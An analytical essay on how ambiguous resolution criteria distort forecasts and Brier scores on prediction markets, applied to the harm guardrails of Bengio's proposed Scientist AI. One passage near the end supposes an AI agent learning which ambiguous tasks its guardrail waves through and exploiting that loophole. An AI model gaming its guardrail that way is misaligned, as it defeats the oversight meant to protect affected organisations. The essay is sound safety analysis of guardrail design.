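Ambiguity can distort a forecast even when forecasters know about it and make no mistakes. For example, before the truce of April 2026, the Israel–Hezbollah ceasefire question could be read narrowly, as requiring Hezbollah itself to accept a deal, or broadly, as counting any deal that halted the fighting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the narrow reading has a 5% chance of coming true and the broad reading has a 40% chance. Suppose also that when the two readings give different answers, the resolver has a 30% chance of choosing the broad one.

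| What happens | Chance | Chance that the question then resolves Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah accepts a deal that halts the fighting | 5% | 100% |
| A deal halts the fighting without Hezbollah's acceptance | 35% | 30% |
| No deal halts the fighting | 60% | 0% |

The chance of Yes is

5% + 0.3 × 35% = 15.5%.

If the narrow reading has probability *n*, the broad one has probability *b*, and the resolver chooses the broad one with probability *r* when the two give different answers, the chance of Yes is *n* + *r*(*b* − *n*).

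A forecaster who answers 15.5% would look perfectly calibrated, because over many questions like this one, 15.5% would resolve Yes. But that figure is three times too high for a reader who wants to know whether Hezbollah will accept a deal, and less than half the correct probability for one who wants to know whether the fighting will stop.

The scoring makes this worse because it rewards predicting the resolver. A forecaster who reports 15.5%, the chance that the question resolves yes, has an expected Brier score of 0.131. One who correctly puts the chance that the fighting will stop at 40%, and reports that, has a worse expected score of 0.191. A good score on such a question therefore partly reflects an understanding of the resolver, and a calibration check can't separate that from an understanding of the conflict.

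Changes in the forecast are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the resolver has a 30% chance of choosing the broad reading. If peace talks go well and the probability on that reading rises from 40% to 60%, while the probability on the narrow one stays at 5%, the forecast rises from 15.5% to 21.5%. It rises by the same amount if nothing changes in Lebanon but the resolver's chance of choosing the broad reading goes from 30% to about 47%.

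### How far off the forecast can be

There is a limit to this distortion. Let *Y* be the event that the question resolves Yes and *E* the event that its author intended to ask about. Annulment aside, either *Y* happens without *E*, or *E* happens without *Y*, or the two agree. The cases in which both happen add equally to the two probabilities and cancel, so

*P*(*Y*) − *P*(*E*) = *P*(*Y* and not *E*) − *P*(*E* and not *Y*).

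Neither term on the right can be negative. The difference therefore can't be larger than their sum, which is the probability that the official answer and the intended event disagree.

Now suppose that the intended event is one of the available readings, and that the resolver always picks one of them and gets the facts right. The official answer can then disagree with the intended event only when the readings come apart, meaning that they give different answers. If *D* is the probability that they come apart,

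|*P*(*Y*) − *P*(*E*)| ≤ *D*.

In the ceasefire example, *D* is 35%. The forecast of 15.5% is 10.5 percentage points from the narrow reading and 24.5 from the broad one, both within the limit. If the resolver may also get the facts wrong, one adds the chance of that to *D*.

The limit also covers unnoticed mismatches if the author's intent counts as another reading. The criteria in the unemployment question for June 2027 are clear, but they give a different answer from the one the author intended if the rate peaks in March and falls by June. If that has a 4% chance of happening, and the answers can't differ in any other case, the forecast for June can be at most four percentage points away from the probability the author wanted.

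*D* depends on what has already happened, so a wording that was safe for months can fail completely in a day. Once Israel had agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, the chance that the readings would differ was close to 100%. The limit is also in percentage points, so it constrains forecasts of rare events only weakly. If the intended event has a 1% chance and *D* is 2%, the forecast could be anything from 0% to 3%.

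The limit also helps to reconcile the LessWrong user's guess with the lower rates. Suppose "more than 10%" refers to percentage points. If learning the correct reading would move a forecast by that much, there must be more than a 10% chance that the readings give different answers. If this is true of a third of Metaculus' AI questions, the readings should give different answers in at least 3.3% of them. That is compatible with an annulment rate of 8%, although the 8% covers all subjects and some of these conflicts lead to a disputed answer instead of an annulment.

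### Whether a little ambiguity is tolerable

*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* begins with an earlier Venezuelan dispute, over the presidential election of July 2024. Polymarket's rules named official information from Venezuela as the primary source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. The government announced that Nicolás Maduro had won, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. Maduro's price was 75% on August 2 and 57% on August 5. The next day the market, on which $6.15 million had been bet, resolved for González. Metaculus resolved its question for Maduro, and Manifold avoided the problem by asking whom the electoral council would declare the winner.

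By August there was little doubt that Maduro had won on the official count and lost on the credible one. In the formula above, *n* was therefore close to 0 and *b* close to 1, so the price was about *r*, the chance that the resolver would follow the official count. Trading on how a resolver will decide is common. Jia and colleagues found that nearly all of the 2,358 disputed markets they examined had trades within 24 hours of the dispute.

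The essay's author argues in the comments that even a 5% rate of ambiguous resolutions would be a serious problem. If a security had a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head, investors couldn't tell whether a drop in the security's price meant that Google was in trouble or that its chief executive was losing hair.

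The author also thinks that ambiguity discourages the trades that keep prices consistent. Suppose one market puts an event at 70% and another at 80%. A trader can buy Yes on the first for 70 cents and No on the second for 20 cents, and if both markets resolve the same way, collect a dollar for a profit of 10 cents. But if the first market resolves No and the second Yes, the trader loses all 90 cents, so a 10% chance of that result would erase the expected profit. Traders can't safely correct the price gap unless they have compared the two sets of rules.

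One commenter argued that people could price in the risk. Someone with bets in 10,000 markets, 500 of which resolve in a surprising way, would gain from the surprises about as often as they lost. That works for the trader, whose gains and losses cancel, but it doesn't help someone who consults a single market to find out who won an election. An average *D* of 5% could mean that every forecast is off by up to five points, which most readers could tolerate, or that 95% of the questions are fine and the rest are useless. The author suspects the truth is closer to the latter, with the failures concentrated in controversial questions, where people most need a source they can trust. The Polymarket disputes over ceasefires and elections are consistent with that suspicion, but nobody seems to have measured *D* by subject.

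Other LessWrong users reply that precision has drawbacks too. If every question needed rules as detailed as Metaculus', many people wouldn't bother to ask, and a rough forecast may be more useful than none. Detailed rules can also diverge from the question in the headline. Kalshi once had a contract on whether student debt would be forgiven. Its rules carefully defined broad relief but required a law or an executive order, so when relief came by another route, traders who had correctly predicted it lost.

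The formula shows how a precise rule can make a forecast less useful. Suppose debt relief has a 20% chance of coming through a law or an executive order and a 10% chance of coming only by some other route. The question's author wants to know about relief of any kind, so the intended probability is 30%. Under a rule like Kalshi's, which counts only laws and executive orders, the correct forecast is 20%. Under a vague rule, with an 80% chance that the resolver would accept the other route, it is 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 28%, which is closer to the intended 30%. The precise rule is fairer to forecasters, because they know exactly what will count, but it gives readers a less useful forecast unless the author thinks of the other route and adds it to the list.

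## Asking a predictive AI a question with resolution criteria

A forecast can be accurate about how a question will resolve and still mislead someone who wanted to know about the event. The same can happen with a probability from a predictive AI. If the system returns 30% for a statement, the number could be:

- the chance of the event that the user wanted to know about
- the chance that one particular reading of the statement is true
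- the chance that a resolver would declare the answer to be Yes

These chances can differ widely even when nobody doubts the facts. Once Strategy disclosed on June 1, 2026, that it had sold bitcoin, the chance that it had sold before the deadline was about 100%. If the question required public confirmation by midnight on May 31, the chance of a Yes was zero. The chance that UMA's voters would choose Yes was in between, and estimating it meant studying the voters. A user who typed the market's title into a predictive AI could have received any of these numbers.

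### What a system learns from resolved questions

Forecasting platforms have resolved many thousands of questions, which makes them an obvious source of training examples. Each has a text and an official answer. Suppose the official answer to questions of a certain kind is Yes with probability *r*, and the system answers *q*. Its expected Brier score is

*r*(*q* − 1)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

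The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the score is best when *q* equals *r*. Training therefore moves the system's forecast towards the chance of an official Yes, whatever the question writers wanted to find out.

Suppose a system is asked 100 questions about possible missile launches, and each resolves Yes only if a defence ministry confirms the launch. If 30 launches happen and the ministry stays silent about three of them, 27 questions resolve Yes. A system that can't tell which questions are more likely to resolve Yes does best by answering 27% to each.

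An error of three percentage points may not matter much for missiles, but computer break-ins could go unreported more often, because victims may not notice them. A system trained on official answers would learn to treat a break-in that nobody reports in time as a No. That would be a flaw in a guardrail, which should also stop break-ins that would go unnoticed.

The Scientist AI's distinction between "someone claimed *x*" and *x* as a fact could avoid this. It would treat an official answer as a communication act, such as "Metaculus declared in July 2028 that the break-in question resolved No." That record is true even if an agent did break into a company. When a record contains a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer, a component that proposes explanations, to include the claim being true among them. Training then makes the system give the fact its own probability.

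In the missile example, 73 questions resolved No, but a launch had happened in three of those cases, so the chance of a launch after an official No is about 4%. The system couldn't work this out from the official answers alone, because 27 Yes answers fit 30 launches of which the ministry confirmed 90% just as well as 54 launches of which it confirmed half. Only other evidence, such as radar records, can distinguish the two.

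Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the best explanations will usually include facts about the world, because one fact can explain many separate reports. This is plausible for missile launches, which leave many traces, but less so for a break-in that only one company knows about.

If the separation between facts and claims works, a user can ask about the event in the factual form and about the resolver's decision in the form of a communication act. The factual form still doesn't settle what the words mean. Whether "An AI agent broke into a company" is presented as a fact or as somebody's claim, it is unclear whether accessing unlocked files counts as breaking in.

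### What the design requires of meaning

The formal model gives each statement only one variable, so two readings of the same sentence must share it. The probability must therefore include any doubt about which reading applies.

Bengio and colleagues need a Predictor to have what they call semantic coverage, which means it doesn't confidently exclude the reading the user intended unless the data logically rule that reading out. Ambiguity should then make the answer less certain instead of leading to a confident misreading.

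Bengio and colleagues assume that a Predictor will have semantic coverage if it has enough data and computing power. Existing language models support this assumption, but they acknowledge that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a variable has its intended meaning. They also argue that each statement has to fit with many others. For example, "An agent broke into the server" has to fit with its French translation, the server's access log and the company's denial. A strange hidden meaning would also have to fit all of these, and it would take more information to describe, so training should penalise it.

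This is a good argument against strange meanings, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two ordinary ones. Most uses of the word "suit" fit both a strict definition and a loose one. When an outfit fits only the loose one, people disagree about whether it is a suit, as they did over Zelenskyy's, and the training data will contain the same disagreement.

The proposed tests have a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a fact and a claim about that fact. They would also check that paraphrases and translations get the same answer, and that the system handles contradictions and logical consequences correctly. These tests can detect inconsistency, but a system that counted reading unlocked files as a break-in in every paraphrase and translation would pass, even if the user meant to exclude such cases.

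The definition of semantic coverage doesn't set a minimum probability for the intended reading or specify how to weight two reasonable readings. Bengio and colleagues leave people to choose which harmful event to guard against, because that is a moral decision. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think their own definition needs to be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and isn't a goal for the Predictor.

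Meanings might also change during training. When asked after the talk published as *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meaning of a variable "somehow drifts into some other thing". He has arguments that it shouldn't, but suggested checking whether the system's meanings match those of an ordinary language model. This check should catch large changes, but it would be less useful for ambiguous wording, because an ordinary model can also overlook a possible reading, and in Kota's tests different models tended to fail on the same questions.

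The 2026 paper argues that a little drift would not be dangerous, because the harms it considers require many errors that all favour the same outcome. This argument is weaker if the drift affects a word in the safety rule itself. A guardrail that checks for a "break-in" thousands of times a day could make thousands of errors in the same direction if it applies that word wrongly.

### What a formal query would have changed

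Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system is safe, which requires a formula that returns 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called such a formula "essentially impossible" in domains that involve humans and society. The failures on forecasting platforms support his view about the words that are hardest to define, but a formal query would have prevented some of those failures.

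| Problem | Example | Effect of a formal query |
|---|---|---|
| Time zone | The Medicare breach happened on June 18 or 19, depending on the time zone | Prevents it, by comparing exact times |
| Threshold | A rate of 4.3% meets "at least 4.3%" but not "above 4.3%" | Prevents it, by requiring `>=` or `>` |
| Scope | Unemployment is high in one month but not on average | Prevents it, by requiring a maximum or a mean |
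| Default | Nothing happens, or a figure is missing | Prevents it, if the program has a rule for each case |
| "Suit" | Zelenskyy's outfit in The Hague | Moves it into the definition of a suit |
| "Performed" | Cardi B's appearance on the porch | Moves it into the definition of performing |
| Silent source | The Department of Defense didn't confirm a missile launch | Moves it into the data, which have no record of the launch |

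The ordinary words "UTC", "at least", "in any month" and "otherwise No" would also have prevented the first four problems. Code makes such choices harder to forget, since a program can't compare two numbers without a comparison sign. But software often fills in a missing choice without warning. For example, many programs use the computer's own time zone if the programmer doesn't specify one.

The ceasefire dispute falls partly into each group. A database might have separate fields for the parties to an agreement and the parties to the fighting, so a query would have had to specify which field Hezbollah belonged in. That would have removed the doubt about the grammar, but someone would still have had to decide whether a conditional commitment made Hezbollah a party to the agreement.

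A query for the AI break-in question might look like this:

`any(i.by_agent and i.gained_access and not i.permitted and not i.instructed for i in incidents_2027)`

Before the program runs, someone has to choose a value for `instructed` when a user has told an agent to get some data "whatever it takes". If a language model chooses the value, its instructions would have to include, in ordinary language, most of the criteria that the code was meant to replace.

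### A procedure for asking

The methods that question writers and resolvers use can be adapted for a predictive AI:

1. **Write the criteria.** Define the terms, dates, thresholds and default as for a forecasting question. If the aim is to learn about the event itself, leave out any requirement that someone confirm it publicly.
2. **Test them on hard cases.** Describe an imagined case completely and ask the system whether it meets the criteria.
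3. **List the readings.** Write each one as a full sentence, so that it becomes a separate statement with its own variable.
4. **Query each reading.** Use the same background information every time.
5. **Query whether the readings differ.** Ask for the probability that one is true and the other false.
6. **Report the range or abstain.** If every reading leads to the same decision, give the range and act on it. If not, have the author choose a reading, or abstain.

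The second step helps separate uncertainty about what the question means from uncertainty about what will happen. If the system gives a 50% chance that an agent will break into a company next year, either kind of uncertainty could be the reason. Suppose instead that the description says an agent read private files on a server with no password and did nothing else. The relevant facts are then settled, so an answer of 50% points to a problem with the wording. A confident answer isn't necessarily right, so the author should decide how each case resolves before comparing that decision with the system's answer. Past disputes are a good source of cases because people have already found the gaps in those questions.

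The fifth step matters because two readings can have the same probability without being true in the same situations. Suppose readings *A* and *B* each have a 0.8% chance and can't both be true. The chance that they differ, *D*, is then 1.6%. The chance that at least one is true is

*P*(*A* or *B*) = (*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) + *D*) / 2 = (0.8% + 0.8% + 1.6%) / 2 = 1.6%.

If the author cares about only one of these outcomes, 0.8% is the right answer on either reading. But an author who learns that the readings describe different events may realise that both are harmful, and then the relevant figure is 1.6%. The fifth query also tests whether the system's answers are consistent, because *D* can't be smaller than the difference between the two probabilities or larger than their sum.

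### Two readings on either side of a 1% threshold

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to collect prices from its suppliers' websites overnight. A guardrail blocks any task with at least a 1% chance that the agent will break into another organisation's computers without being told to. The criteria drafted earlier left open whether reading private files without password protection counts as breaking in. The probabilities below are illustrative.

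| Statement about the task | Probability |
|---|---|
| Narrow reading: the agent gets past a password or another barrier | 0.2% |
| Broad reading: the agent does that or reads unprotected private files | 1.5% |
| The readings differ: the agent only reads unprotected private files | 1.3% |

The guardrail should allow the task on the narrow reading and block it on the broad one. If someone asks only whether the agent will "break into" another organisation's computers, and the system gives the two readings equal weight, it returns 0.85% and the guardrail allows the task. In general, if the broad reading has weight *w*, the answer is

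0.2% + *w* × 1.3%,

which reaches 1% only when *w* is about 62%. The guardrail could therefore allow the task even if the system thought the broad reading slightly more likely to be the intended one.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when a statement about harm has several interpretations, the probability moves away from 0 and 1, "which means probably the request will be rejected". That is true when harm is almost certain on one reading and almost impossible on another, because the average would be near 50%, far above any sensible safety threshold. But his reasoning can fail when harm is unlikely on every reading, as with most rare harms. The choice between the two readings here can change the forecast by only 1.3 percentage points, which would hardly matter in an election forecast but is more than the safety threshold.

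Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different rule, based on log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Their guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the proposed output and withholds the output if the increase reaches a set limit. Suppose the chance of a break-in without the task is 0.1% on both readings. A 1% threshold then corresponds to an increase of 2.31. The increase is 0.69 on the narrow reading, 2.72 on the broad one and 2.15 when the two probabilities are averaged, so this rule would also allow the task. They are right that a hazardous reading moves the guardrail closer to withholding, but here the averaged increase is still below the limit.

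Bengio also wants the system to estimate how far it can trust its own answers. That estimate wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because it measures the gap between the system's answer and the ideal Bayesian posterior. If the data support both readings equally, the ideal posterior is itself 0.85%, so a perfectly trained system could give that answer with great confidence.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would block this task, but it would also block a task with an unambiguous 0.6% risk, a level of risk the company is willing to accept. The procedure is instead to report a range of 0.2% to 1.5%, hold the task, and ask whoever wrote the safety rule whether unprotected files count. If they count, the guardrail blocks the task; otherwise, it allows it. The answer also applies to later tasks with the same ambiguity.

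If nobody is available to answer, the guardrail could use the highest probability on any reasonable reading. Unreasonable readings must be excluded because a guardrail that counted opening a public web page as a break-in would block nearly everything. Holding a task can also do harm, for example when an agent is restoring a hospital's records. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an output is the cautious choice and say that other cases need a separate analysis.

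The requirement for a public statement would have caused a different error. If people detected and confirmed only half of the break-ins, the chance of a confirmed break-in would be 0.75% even on the broad reading, and the guardrail would allow the task because the other half would remain secret.

### Objections

Ambiguous wording can cause a question to fail even when nobody has money at stake. The expert who checked FutureSearch's questions had no bets to protect and still annulled a few. Prediction markets may exaggerate the problem, because bettors have a reason to look for ambiguities that nobody else would care about, as the late betting on Zelenskyy's suit suggests. But nobody seems to have measured how much money raises the dispute rate.

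An AI agent can also have a reason to find gaps. Bengio acknowledges in the 80,000 Hours interview that an agent trained separately from a guardrail could learn how the guardrail responds and find a loophole. In the example, such an agent might come to prefer tasks that involve unprotected files, because the guardrail lets those tasks through. Bengio proposes training the two together so that the agent doesn't exploit places where the guardrail is uncertain. This works for ambiguous wording only if the ambiguity shows up as uncertainty, but an answer of 0.85% looks like confidence that the task is safe.

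Another reply is that an AI could ask what the user meant. IVADO's *When AI Becomes Agentic* (2026), a workshop report from a research consortium in Montreal, describes early results in which asking questions helped agents uncover users' intentions and preferences better than traditional instruction-following. The procedure above includes asking, which would have prevented the Strategy dispute if someone had done it before trading began. In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor wouldn't ask questions, but the software around it could.

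The system still has to notice the ambiguity, and users can't always resolve it. Whoever wrote the ceasefire market had apparently not considered a truce that Hezbollah didn't sign. The question should go to the person responsible for the safety rule, because a user who wants a task approved has a reason to choose the narrow reading. A guardrail that checks thousands of actions an hour can't consult that person every time, but it only needs to when the readings lead to different decisions.

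Most of the statements a predictive AI considers will never be resolved, which is the strongest objection to the comparison with forecasting platforms. Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things nobody can observe directly. If a guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm. In such cases there is no official answer to score a prediction against, so criteria written to produce one might seem pointless.

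Bengio and colleagues deal with unobservable statements by asking about their probabilities. We may never know whether an agent intended to deceive someone, but "the posterior probability that it did is below 1%" is a mathematical claim that is true or false given the data. The question then has a correct answer before any event resolves it, but this approach assumes that the original statement has a clear meaning. In the example, "the posterior probability of a break-in is below 1%" would be true because the posterior is 0.85%, even though the probability on the broad reading is 1.5%.

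Resolution criteria are still useful for statements about intentions or about harms that never happened, because they define what the probability is about, and question writers can test them on imagined cases in which all the facts are specified. But the failure rates from Metaculus and FutureSearch are a poor guide to how well criteria will work here, because both platforms filter out questions that would be hard to resolve. These statements would rarely pass such a filter, so they are probably ambiguous more often than the questions that platforms publish.
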